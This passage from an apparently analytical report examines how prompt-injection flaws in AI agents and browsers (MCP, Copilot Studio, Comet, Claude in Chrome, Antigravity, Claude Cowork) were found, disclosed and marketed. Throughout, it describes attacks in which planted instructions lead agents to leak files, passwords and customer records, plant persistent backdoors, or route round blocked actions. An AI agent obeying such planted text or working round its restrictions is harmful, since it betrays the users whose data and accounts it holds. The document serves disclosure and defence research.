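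Publishing was defensible, because Anthropic had no fix on the way and users could protect themselves by taking these applications off the public internet. It was also risky, because many customers run this software themselves and have to update it. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw as exploited 54 days after OX published. The listing shows that some customers were still running old versions after a fix existed, but it doesn't prove that the attackers learned of the flaw from OX.

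OX also had a commercial interest, as it announced in the same post that its products could now detect the risky use of stdio in customers' code.

### What has changed in MCP

Nine days after OX first contacted Anthropic, the MCP project updated its security file to recommend using stdio adapters with caution. OX's researchers told VentureBeat that this "didn't fix anything". As of 1 May, MCP's architecture was unchanged.

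The guidance has since become more explicit. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 *Security Policy* warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once a client starts it. Developers who run servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. The project's security group has also taken up process isolation for stdio and ways for clients to verify the programs they start.

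The policy also has a procedure for flaws that several of MCP's official SDKs share. The maintainers who receive a report check whether other SDKs have the same flaw, then try to release the fixes and advisories together. The procedure doesn't cover products such as LiteLLM and Windsurf, so a finder would still have to contact each maker separately.

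## Zenity's conference disclosures and the case against private reporting

Zenity sells software that monitors and restricts companies' AI agents, and it presents its largest findings at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas each August. In 2025 it presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on workplace assistants. In 2026 it presented PleaseFix, a set of attacks on AI browsers, two days after announcing a $125 million funding round. Zenity reported these attacks to vendors before publishing them, but its co-founder and technology chief, Michael Bargury, has argued that routine private reporting of prompt injections misleads the people it should protect. Zenity's cases are some of the best evidence for and against that view.

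### AgentFlayer

On 6 August 2025, Zenity (2025) announced AgentFlayer, a set of attacks that worked against ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Einstein assistant, Google Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the code editor Cursor. All the attacks relied on indirect prompt injection. In the Cursor attack, the attacker's text arrived in a ticket from Jira, a system for tracking work, and made the agent collect passwords and keys from the developer's machine.

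The Salesforce attack could begin with a form on the victim company's website, as ForcedLeak and PipeLeak later did. The attacker's entry stayed in the customer database until a sales employee asked Einstein a routine question, such as what their latest cases were. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Einstein then replaced all the customers' email addresses with addresses at the attacker's domain. Each new address contained the old one in encoded form, so the attacker could tell which customer each message was meant for. A company monitoring for unusual data transfers would have seen none, because its own staff would send the messages to the attacker one at a time.

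Salesforce said it fixed the vulnerability on 11 July, 26 days before the conference. In August it announced a confirmation step for changes to contact details. This is the kind of change that would stop Zenity's attack, so it may have been less proactive than Salesforce made it sound.

To test Copilot Studio, Zenity copied a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted. The agent acted on any email sent to its inbox. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the researchers first got it to reveal its data sources and tools. They then sent an email that posed as a correction to the agent's instructions and asked for customer records, and the agent emailed the records back within seconds.

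Zenity reported this flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft fixed it 62 days later and paid $8,000. Zenity published the details in July. The attack had stopped working more than three months before the Black Hat audience heard about it.

Zenity's press release also made the result sound bigger than it was. It described an agent "showcased by Microsoft on stage" that leaked "entire CRM databases". According to Sharbat, the researchers attacked their own replica, in which one file held about ten rows, and they extracted customer records by the dozen, as many as fitted into one email. Using a replica was the right way to test, but a reader of the release could easily think that Zenity had emptied McKinsey's database. Zenity also counted more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents online that would reveal their internal tools. Knowing those tools would help an attacker choose a target, but the count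 doesn't show that the agents would leak data.

OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot Studio team issued patches. Zenity wrote that "multiple vendors" had refused to issue them because they considered the behaviour intended, but it didn't name those vendors. Customers most need a warning when a vendor refuses to act, yet people who used Gemini or Cursor couldn't tell from the announcement whether the attacks on those products still worked.

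### PleaseFix

An AI browser contains an agent that can read pages, click, type and open tabs while the user is logged in to email, shopping and other accounts. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a page on one site from reading or controlling a page on another. This rule does little to restrain an agent that can use every tab as the user would.

Zenity took the name PleaseFix from ClickFix, in which attackers use a fake error message to trick a person into running a harmful command. In PleaseFix, the attacker tricks the agent instead. Zenity (2026) published the first two attacks on 3 March, both against Perplexity's Comet browser. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains one of them. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions far below the visible text. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent follows the instructions to the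 attacker's website, which directs it to a file on the user's computer. The agent reads the file, puts its contents into a web address and visits that address. The second attack uses the victim's unlocked extension for 1Password, a password manager, to steal passwords or take over the whole account.

At Black Hat in August, Zenity extended PleaseFix to four more browser agents. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists the attacks without CVE numbers.

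| Browser agent | What Zenity made it do | Reported | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Send out local files; give an attacker control of the machine | 22 October 2025 (files) | Perplexity rated the file attack critical and blocked the agent from local files |
| Claude in Chrome | Copy a Gmail inbox, share a Google Drive, take over a Slack account | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | Anthropic's programme closed both reports without a fix |
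| ChatGPT Atlas | Send phishing messages to WhatsApp contacts; place an Amazon order | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February but issued no patch |
| Gemini in Chrome | Give an attacker control of the machine | Zenity gives no date | Zenity gives none |
| Copilot in Edge | Corrupt a database on the user's machine | Zenity gives no date | Zenity gives none |

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes and others said the behaviour was intended, but it doesn't identify which companies gave which response. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the attacks on Claude and Atlas were still unpatched when Zenity published them. 1Password traced the fault in its case to Perplexity's browser, though SC Media reports that both companies introduced stricter controls.

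Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes what happened to the reports sent to Anthropic. HackerOne closed the second within a day as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January, Anthropic closed the first as "informative", a label for reports that need no fix, and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. It may have ruled this way because the programme, which it has since closed, excluded adversarial testing of models.

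The missing CVE number is hardest to justify for Comet. Comet is installed software, Perplexity rated the flaw critical, and the repair added a specific restriction. Users could have learned from a CVE record which version contained that restriction, whereas Zenity's timeline gives only dates.

Other attacks on the same kind of product did receive CVE numbers. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes BragJack, in which a malicious browser extension feeds its own instructions to the browser's assistant. Gal Weizman of Forever Security found five products vulnerable to it and earned more than $20,000 in bounties. The work led to CVE-2026-0628 for Chrome and CVE-2026-55945 for Edge. The vendors had failed to isolate the assistant from extensions, a flaw they could identify and fix without deciding what to do about prompt injection in general.

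### The research and the sales pitch

In the AgentFlayer release, Zenity's chief executive said that attackers were already exploiting such systems, then added: "This is why Zenity has built the industry's first agent-centric security platform." The release included no example of a real attack. It listed the number of a booth where visitors could see the demonstrations and get advice on securing their agents.

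Zenity also sold protection for AI browsers while its Comet report was secret. On 4 December 2025, 43 days after reporting the flaw, Zenity (2025) announced that its product now covered AI browsers. Perplexity contacted Zenity to acknowledge the flaw the same day. The announcement didn't break the embargo, but customers couldn't know that Zenity was aware of an unfixed critical flaw in one of those browsers.

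In its funding announcement before Black Hat, Zenity (2026) cited AgentFlayer, the Comet attack and the Copilot Studio flaw as evidence of its leadership. Afterwards, the company described its week of funding, research and a new free scanning service as "one argument told three ways", and invited readers to sign up for a product demonstration.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* concludes that OpenAI's filters failed because each judged whether something looked bad, and PleaseFix is designed to fool such judgements. Yet Zenity advertises that its own product blocks harmful actions "by understanding an agent's intent". The product may block strictly once it has classed an action as harmful, but someone who can mislead the browser about the user's intent may be able to mislead the product too. Zenity's funding announcement cites no trial of the product against PleaseFix.

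*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a post on the blog Office 365 for IT Pros, criticizes the many security reports whose "overhyped text" serves only to make the company behind them look good. But it takes Zenity's Copilot Studio report seriously because Microsoft's security team did, "so we should too". This is a sensible way to read research from a company with something to sell. Microsoft had no reason to pay $8,000 for a flaw that didn't exist, although the payment doesn't confirm the claim about "entire CRM databases".

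The post also bears on what a buyer can expect from Zenity, because outside companies can work only with the data and controls that Microsoft gives them. The author therefore expects that dealing with prompt injection will remain Microsoft's job. Finding a single theft in the logs would be very hard.

Independent work supports the central PleaseFix finding. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests of seven browser agents in January and February 2026, including all five that Zenity attacked. In some cases, the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. PleaseFix also won the 2026 Pwnie Award for AI security research, according to Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners*. The Pwnies are an annual prize within the profession, so the award suggests that other researchers thought the work was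 good, though it doesn't show what they thought of the marketing.

### Bargury's argument

Bargury set out the case against routine private reporting in April 2025, on the website mbgsec, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Vendors ask researchers to report successful prompt injections privately, which implies that this is the responsible thing to do.
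2. Prompt injection can't be fixed. A vendor can block one prompt, but somebody will find another, often the same day.
3. When a vendor calls the flaw "fixed", defenders relax, although an attacker can still make the agent do anything it can do for its user.
4. The danger comes from the vendor's choice about how much power to give the agent. Customers can't judge that choice without seeing examples of what goes wrong.
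5. Researchers should therefore treat injections like malware. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft or Apple. Defenders share it at once, usually as a hash, a short fingerprint that lets other people's software recognise the file.

Bargury makes an exception for fixable mistakes in an agent's design, where "disclosure helps". A finder should report those mistakes but leave out the particular prompt. The CVE Program made a similar distinction in August 2026, when it advised against assigning a CVE number to every way past an imperfect filter.

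Bargury had an interest in the conclusion. If vendors can't fix prompt injection, companies have more reason to buy protection elsewhere. Publishing sooner also gets a security company publicity sooner. But the argument undermines Zenity's marketing too, because if each new injection is as ordinary as a new virus, there is little reason to give a collection of them a name and a press release. Zenity's wording reflects this conflict. In *PleaseFix*, a conference abstract, Bargury (2026) calls the browsers' behaviours "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and, a few sentences later, presents PleaseFix as "a new vulnerability class".

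### Does "fixed" mislead because of the embargo?

The second step has good support. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI said some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist. Willison (2025) quoted another writer's argument that attackers can imitate any marker a vendor adds to set trusted instructions apart. Seven months after Microsoft fixed the flaw Zenity had found in Copilot Studio, Capsule found that a stranger could again make an agent there email out customer data. Microsoft 365 Copilot went through the same cycle several times.

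The third step is weaker, because defenders are misled mostly by vendors that announce a fix without saying what it fixed, or announce nothing, and not by private reporting itself. Zenity kept its Copilot Studio report private until Microsoft had acted. Sharbat then told readers that the fix was probably a filter and that "prompt injection is still possible". They got an accurate warning, and attackers didn't get the prompt while it still worked. Vendors could include the same warning in their own advisories.

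The comparison with malware also fails because Zenity's researchers developed the prompts themselves. Defenders usually find a virus because somebody has already used it, so sharing it gives that attacker no new information. Defenders can also share a virus's hash, which lets software recognise the file without helping anyone to build it. A published prompt is the attack itself, and a hash of it would be nearly useless because changing one word changes the hash. Bargury's rule therefore fits injections that criminals are already using much better than those that researchers invent.

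### What an embargo protected in Comet

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Bargury's post. The closest is Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which separates attacks that use hidden instructions into parts, much as Capsule's Naor Paz did. No vendor can yet make an agent ignore every hidden instruction. An injection alone can plant false information in a chat, but stealing private data also requires access to it and a way to send it out. Trail of Bits blames inadequate isolation between these parts, a problem that web engineers have dealt with before.

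After Zenity reported the Comet attack, Perplexity changed the browser's code so that no prompt could make the agent open local files, which was one part of the attack. Until then, any attacker who learned the method could have tried it with an ordinary calendar invitation, so keeping it secret protected Comet's users from copies of the attack while Perplexity worked on the fix.

The embargo also gave Zenity time to check the repair. Perplexity delivered a fix on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report. Four days later Zenity found that a different form of the same file address got past the fix, and it extended its deadline from 90 days to 120. Perplexity issued another patch, which Zenity confirmed on 13 February, and Zenity published 18 days later. If it had published at 90 days, it would have described the attack before there was any fix, and if it had published as soon as the first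 patch arrived, readers could have found the same gap.

In March, Zenity wrote that the agent could no longer open local files "no matter the prompt or the situation". By August, Zenity had bypassed the block again by adding text to the end of the file's address. It concluded that each patch had blocked only the specific method it had reported. This partly supports Bargury, but a mistake in a list of blocked addresses is an ordinary bug. Perplexity can fix it and test the fix in a way that isn't possible with a filter for malicious text.

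Claude in Chrome also had a fixable flaw. The security company Koi found that any website could take control of the extension because its messaging code trusted a whole family of web addresses. Koi told users to check their version number, which helps only if an update fixes the flaw.

Atlas shows the limits of such restrictions. Zenity's researchers spent a couple of days trying to make its agent press Amazon's final purchase button, but failed because OpenAI had blocked that action in code. They then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. Atlas never pressed the button, but the victim would still have paid for the attacker's goods.

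Stronger restrictions also make the product less useful. The University of Washington researchers saw no clear way to solve the problem while keeping the browsers' abilities, and Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser they tested, was also the least capable. OpenAI and Perplexity declined their report, even though Perplexity had rated Zenity's file attack critical. Perplexity may have responded differently because Zenity reported one attack route that it could close, while the researchers described a weakness in the whole idea of the product. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, said competitive pressure was driving companies to release these browsers. Zenity has complained that vendors loosen hard restrictions to keep up with rivals.

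### Waiting for Black Hat

Bargury's argument is strongest when the vendor has said it won't act. After Anthropic closed Zenity's reports on 27 January 2026, Zenity had no fix to wait for. By Bargury's reasoning, Claude's users should have heard about the danger then. Zenity published the attack 190 days later, on 5 August, during Black Hat and in the same week as its funding announcement.

Zenity had already published an analysis of the extension's risks when Anthropic released it, and in March it said PleaseFix affected browsers from several vendors, though it named only Comet. It gives no reason for holding back the Claude findings until August. Publishing the details in January would have given attackers a working method against an unpatched product, which is a fair reason for caution, but publishing them in August carried the same risk.

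Zenity could have published a shorter warning in January, without the hidden email or the code. It could have told people that an email can take over Claude in Chrome, that the "ask before acting" mode doesn't reliably prevent this, and that they should keep the extension out of any browser profile where they are logged in to Gmail.

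## Flaws published soon after an AI agent's own release

Brave, another browser maker, reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser in July 2025, 16 days after its release, and published it 26 days later. The report came nearly three months before Zenity reported a different attack on Comet. Other finders have since published attacks sooner after release. They published one on Google's coding tool Antigravity a week after its release in November 2025, and one on Anthropic's Claude Cowork two days after its release, in January 2026. The vendor's publicity for the vulnerable product's launch gives the finder an audience, and users get the warning while they are still deciding what to connect to the new agent.

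### A rival tests Comet

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Brave was then building an agent into Leo, its browser's assistant, and looked at existing products for comparison. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser gave the model the page's text without separating it from the user's request.

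In Brave's demonstration, the attacker leaves a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. A user opens the page and asks Comet for a summary. Comet looks up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and starts a login, which causes Perplexity to email a one-time password. Comet then reads the password in the user's Gmail and replies to the comment with the address and password. The attacker can now take over the user's Perplexity account without having controlled any website.

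Perplexity made a first fix within two days of the report. Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 11 August, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and two days later a final test suggested that the attack no longer worked. Brave published on 20 August. It then tested further, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, added a note to the post and reported the problem again.

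Brave had therefore described an attack that was still only partly blocked. It could have lowered this risk by waiting longer after the 13 August test and trying other wordings of the attack before publishing.

### What a competitor's disclosure changes

Brave offers a replacement for Comet, whereas Capsule and Zenity sell protection for the platforms they attack. That gives Brave a reason to look hard for flaws in Comet and to publish them before Comet has gained many users. Brave's own agent, in Leo, was still in development in August 2025, so outsiders couldn't yet run the same attack on it, and the lack of published flaws was no evidence of how safe it would be.

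Brave's interest probably also shaped its advice. Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating the user's request from the page's text, checking each action against that request, asking before sensitive actions, and keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. The advice is sensible, but it also resembles a description of the browser Brave said it was building.

None of this affects whether the attack worked. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and changed its product, which is better evidence than Brave's claims about a rival. The University of Washington's tests and Zenity's later attacks on Comet also point to the same weakness. Readers have good reason to doubt a competitor's suggestion that its own product is safer, but much less reason to doubt a flaw that the vendor has confirmed.

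A competitor may also be unusually well placed to help, because its engineers have to solve the same problem. Sahib, Brave's vice-president for privacy and security, writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's work influenced other vendors and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, though OpenAI could have reached some of these ideas independently. When Brave published two more browser flaws in October, Willison couldn't tell from its post whether the vendors had fixed them, which users need to know regardless of who finds a flaw.

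### A week of attacks on Antigravity

Antigravity is a code editor in which AI agents plan changes, write code and run commands. Google released it on 18 November 2025, and by 25 November at least four researchers or companies had published attacks on it.

deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), a post by the researcher Adam Swanda, describes a flaw Swanda found on release day. Google's standing instructions told the model to obey any text inside a special tag and not to mention it to the user. Antigravity didn't remove this tag from web pages, so an attacker could put it on a page and have the agent treat the text as coming from Google. Swanda's injection sometimes worked without the tag and always worked with it.

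The security company Mindgard found a way to plant a lasting backdoor in Antigravity, described in its *Forced Descent* (2025). Antigravity reads rules from a file in the project and tells the model to follow them without exception. An attacker can publish a project whose rules make the agent replace Antigravity's list of MCP servers with the attacker's own. The list contains commands that Antigravity runs every time it starts, even with no project open, and removing and reinstalling the program doesn't stop this.

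Antigravity asks whether the user trusts a project before opening it, but if the user answers no, the agent never loads, so anyone who wants to use the product has to answer yes. Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Google based Antigravity, lets a user answer no and keep working with some restrictions. Mindgard's attack also worked with every Antigravity setting at its strictest.

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of other companies' AI products, hid instructions for Google's Antigravity agent in tiny type in an online programming guide. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how the agent read the guide and collected the developer's passwords and code. A setting blocked the agent from opening the password file, so it printed the file with a terminal command. It then had Antigravity's browser agent visit a web address containing the stolen text. Google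 had approved the site in advance, although anyone can create an address there and read the requests sent to it.

Johann Rehberger published five flaws in Antigravity, Google's code editor. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google had paid $2.4 billion to license the code of another editor, Windsurf, and Antigravity inherited flaws that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf's makers in May 2025. He had written about some of them in August, so when Google launched Antigravity, attackers could already learn how to attack it from articles about Windsurf.

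### Is a listed risk still a zero-day?

Google answered both Swanda and Mindgard by pointing to a public page of known issues. Rehberger writes that Google began this list only after researchers started sending reports. One of its two entries warned that injected instructions could make the agent leak data, and the other that they could make it run commands.

All these attacks were zero-days on 25 November by the third of CERT/CC's definitions, which covers flaws that become public before a fix exists. This is true even if the vendor had already listed the risk. The first definition requires that the vendor not know of the flaw, so a listed risk matters only if the listing describes that specific flaw. Google knew that an injection could leak data, but that doesn't show it knew that its approved sites included one that an attacker could monitor.

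Several of the attacks fell outside the list. The entry on running commands applied only if the user let the agent run some commands automatically, and Google asked for reports of attacks that worked with this setting off, as Mindgard's did. Both entries also excluded the browser agent, which PromptArmor's attack used. Swanda noted that the linked entry covered data leaking through image addresses, a somewhat different problem, but accepted that Google might want to treat all such injections as one risk.

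On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the first entry. It had mentioned only leaks through formatted text, but now covered "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means". Google hadn't told Mindgard about the change. A vendor should be able to improve such a page, but unless it dates the changes, nobody can check later whether a report was really a duplicate. The new wording was also less useful to customers, because developers can't tell from "other means" what to avoid.

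A better list would include the date of each entry, the settings that expose the user, and whether a fix is coming. It would work much like an advisory, whereas Google's list served mainly to close reports.

### Does an embargo then serve anyone?

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* requires finders to wait for a fix before publishing if they want a reward, and adds, "we buy bugs, not silence". But Willison (2025) pointed out in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that flaws on the known-issues list earn nothing. When Google closed a report as known, it therefore also removed the finder's financial reason to wait.

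An embargo on the inherited flaws Rehberger published would have achieved little, because the methods had been public for months and developers could protect themselves by turning off automatic commands. Rehberger still withheld the working attacks, and he held back other flaws until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or ran out of time to do so.

PromptArmor's decision is harder to defend. It didn't report its attack privately, because Google had already acknowledged the risk of data theft. But if PromptArmor had given Google a day's notice, Google could have taken the dangerous site off its approved list in minutes. This would have stopped anyone from copying the published attack exactly, though Antigravity would still have been unsafe because PromptArmor had three other ways to get data out.

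Mindgard reported the flaw it had found to Google on 19 November. Google closed the report on 21 November as intended behaviour, then reopened it the same day after Mindgard objected. On 25 November, Mindgard published the flaw with the text of the malicious rules and described it as "deliberately unmitigated", although the report was open again. No setting protected users, who could only avoid strangers' projects and check one file by hand. Mindgard could have given them that advice without publishing the rules. Later on 25 November, Google passed the report to the product team and said the flaw was probably not severe enough for a reward.

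Google followed a more usual process for a later flaw, which also got past Antigravity's strictest mode. According to *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026), Pillar Security reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, Google fixed it 52 days later and paid a bounty, and Pillar published on 20 April, 51 days after the fix. This shows that an embargo on an Antigravity flaw could work once Google had agreed that there was something to fix. Google seems to have made slower progress on the November flaws. The security testing company CovertSwarm wrote that the core problems remained two months after Google listed them.

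Mindgard's own records also show why dates need checking. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity* (2025), a short notice about the same flaw, gives 10 November as the discovery date, eight days before Google released the product, and lists the flaw as "Fixed and Approved" by 15 November. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025) gives the correct dates and lists no fix. Anyone who relied on the short notice would have wrongly believed that the flaw was fixed before the product's release.

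### Claude Cowork and the report from October

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that can read and change files in a folder on the user's computer. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 12 January 2026. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim gives Cowork a folder of property documents, then adds a file from the internet that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. The file contains instructions in white, one-point type. Cowork follows them and, without ever asking for approval, uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and part of a social security number to the attacker's Anthropic account.

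Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can connect to only a few approved sites, which have to include Anthropic's own servers. The attacker's instructions include a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the stolen file goes to that account on those servers.

This is the attack Rehberger had used against Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had known about it for 79 days when it released Cowork. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic first refused the report, then reversed that decision on 30 October. By then Rehberger had published the method, though not the exact prompt. If Anthropic had accepted the report at once and agreed to the usual 90 days, the embargo would have lasted until 23 January. Cowork would still have had the flaw on release day, but PromptArmor would have had no published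 method to build on.

Rehberger had also suggested fixing this by letting the virtual machine communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes essentially that change. A program inside Cowork's virtual machine now checks each request to Anthropic and blocks any that carries someone else's key. Anthropic couldn't easily do this on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

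Anthropic gives no date for the fix. On 16 January, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that the company was deploying updates to the virtual machine. The same day, according to Willison, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its $20 plan, after first offering it to those who paid at least $100 a month. Anthropic's description of the fix was new when Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 May, and customers who used Cowork between those dates can't tell from it when they became safe.

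Anthropic describes this under the heading "Risk we missed" and attributes the discovery to an outside report. The word "missed" is too favorable to Anthropic, given what Rehberger had sent it in October.

### How an open report follows the code

Vendors usually track a report under the product in which the finder demonstrated the flaw, but the faulty part may be in several products, including unreleased ones. When Anthropic reused its approach to network access in Cowork and Google licensed Windsurf's code, the flaws carried over. Journalists can also lose track of where a flaw was found. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces the flaw to Claude Code, but Rehberger had found it in the chat product.

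The same flaw can do more damage in the new product. Rehberger's attack could take a past conversation or an uploaded file in chat, but in Cowork it could take documents from the user's own computer. Anthropic had designed Cowork for people who don't write code. *Using Cowork safely* advises them to avoid giving it sensitive files such as financial documents, and Anthropic also asked them to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor reasonably objected that ordinary office workers can't be expected to recognise a prompt injection. It gave this as a reason for going public, since a user who has seen an example at least knows what to look for.

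A vendor could avoid much of this by searching its open and recently closed reports for every component it plans to reuse before releasing a new product. It should also reassess any severity score it carries over from the old product.

Microsoft has since released an agent with a similar name, Copilot Cowork, which can act on a user's files, email and Teams messages. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes a file theft there to a different weakness: Microsoft let the agent send emails and Teams messages without approval. The attack often succeeded against recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that single attacks on that model succeed only about 0.1% of the time in a standard test, so a low average success rate gives customers little assurance about a particular product. Asking for approval would help, though perhaps less than one would hope,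 since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of such requests.

### No CVE numbers

None of the finders or vendors mentions a CVE number for the launch-period attacks:

| Product and finder | Reported | Published | Vendor's reply | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Brave | 16 days after release | 42 days after release | Acknowledged in two days | Incomplete at publication |
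| Antigravity, Swanda | 1 day after | 7 days after | Intended behaviour | None at publication |
| Antigravity, Mindgard | 1 day after | 7 days after | Closed as intended behaviour, then reopened | None at publication |
| Antigravity, PromptArmor | Not reported privately | 7 days after | Had already warned of data theft in general | None at publication |
| Claude Cowork, PromptArmor | 79 days before release, by Rehberger | 2 days after | Promised changes to the virtual machine | By 30 May 2026 |

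All three products include software that users install, so the usual excuse for hosted services is weak. The flaw Mindgard reported at least has an entry in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

Claude Code has had similar flaws. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how a malicious project could make it run an attacker's commands or leak the user's Anthropic key (CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852). Anthropic writes that in three reported Claude Code flaws, the program acted on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted them. Mindgard's victim had already agreed to trust the project, which Google could cite in its defense. But that consent covered only one project, and the planted command ran at every later launch, whatever the user opened.

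## What publishing at a product launch gains and costs

Nearly all the finders in these cases had something to sell. They published between the day of the vendor's fix and about three months after it, and several published when there was no complete fix.

| Flaw and finder | Days from report to fix | Days from fix to publication | CVE number | What the finder was selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak, Capsule | 41 to 52 | 90 | Yes | Protection for agents, launched that day |
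| PipeLeak, Capsule | Unclear | Unclear | None | Protection for agents, launched that day |
| ForcedLeak, Noma | 42 | 17 | None reported | Protection for AI systems |
| Copilot Studio email flaw, Zenity | 62 | 68 to 98 | None reported | Monitoring and control of agents |
| Comet file theft, Zenity | 114 | 18 | None | Monitoring and control of agents |
| Claude in Chrome, Zenity | No fix | Published 190 days after Anthropic closed the reports | None | Monitoring and control of agents |
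| EchoLeak, Aim | At least 90 | 11 to 41 | Yes | AI security software |
| SearchLeak, Varonis | Unclear | 11 | Yes | Data security software |
| CoSnitch, Varonis | At least 230 | 0 | Yes | Data security software |
| ReLeak, Cato | Up to 109 | 18 after the last fix | Yes | Protection for companies' agents |
| Copirate 365, Rehberger | 140 | Unclear | Yes | Nothing |
| Claude's review tool, Guan | Partial fix | Published about five months after the bounty | None | Nothing |
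| MCP's local mode, OX | No fix | Published 98 days after the first report | None for MCP itself | Detection of the flaw in customers' code |
| Comet page summaries, Brave | Incomplete fix | Published 26 days after the report | None | A rival browser |
| Antigravity rules file, Mindgard | No fix | Published 6 days after the report | None | AI security testing |

A company with a product to sell can still publish quickly. Varonis published CoSnitch on the day of the fix and SearchLeak 11 days after Microsoft's fix. ThreatCluster's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* dates the SearchLeak fix to 4 June. The two longest known waits were both for flaws in Copilot Studio. Capsule published on its launch day, and Zenity published shortly before Black Hat. An established company can use a finding at any time of year, but a startup launches only once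 and needs something to show when it does. These 15 cases are known because the finders publicised them, so they can't show how often companies hold research back for a launch.

### What the finder gets

Publishing a vulnerability at launch lets a startup show that a large vendor has confirmed its researchers' finding. On the morning of the launch, readers could not check Capsule Security's (2026) claim that its product "prevents AI agents from being manipulated", but they could look up the CVE number for ShareLeak. A startup that published early would usually have neither a CVE number nor a fix to point to, so it has a commercial reason to coordinate with the vendor.

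The confirmation covers only the attack, though. A company that is very good at breaking into agents can still be mediocre at protecting them, and a buyer who reads about the attack and the product in one announcement can easily assume the product is as good as the research.

Publicity also pays for research that vendors barely reward. A security company can't support a research team on bounties like the $100 that Anthropic paid Guan, but it can if the findings bring in customers or investors. If nobody had been able to make money by announcing the flaws in the table, some might still be secret, or an attacker might have found them.

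A finder can sometimes control the publication date and still collect a bounty. In December 2025, Tenable (2026), another security company, agreed to show Microsoft a draft of its advisory but kept "sole discretion over the final content and publication timeline". Nine days later Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it Critical, and on 1 January it paid a bounty. An unknown startup may find it harder to set such terms than Tenable, which is well established.

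### What customers get

A warning published at a product launch can reach many more people than an advisory would. Microsoft's January record for ShareLeak contained very little information for customers. In April, Capsule had a press release, a funding round and journalists to contact. Several outlets then described the attack in enough detail for a company to recognise its own setup.

But customers got that description when it suited Capsule, and by then some no longer had the logs they needed. Capsule, Guan and OX also all published on 15 April 2026, with no sign that they had coordinated. A security team that used several of the affected products had to work out that it needed to search old logs for signs of ShareLeak, check one setting for PipeLeak, change GitHub workflows and perhaps replace keys because of Guan's attack, and install updates for OX's findings. Each of the three announcements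 included a flaw that somebody had rated "critical", so the label didn't help the team decide what to do first.

Every August, dozens of companies compete for attention around the Black Hat security conference. A short notice when the vendor fixes the flaw, or refuses to, would serve customers better than a full account published at that time.

### How much pressure publication puts on vendors

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether disclosure makes vendors fix flaws faster. They combined records from the early 2000s from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws more quickly than CERT/CC. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the chance of a patch on any given day rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects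 patched faster than companies with closed code.

That is a large effect. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw and a 2.5% chance of patching a public one, then after 90 days the secret flaw has about a 40% chance of still being unpatched, and the public flaw about a 10% chance.

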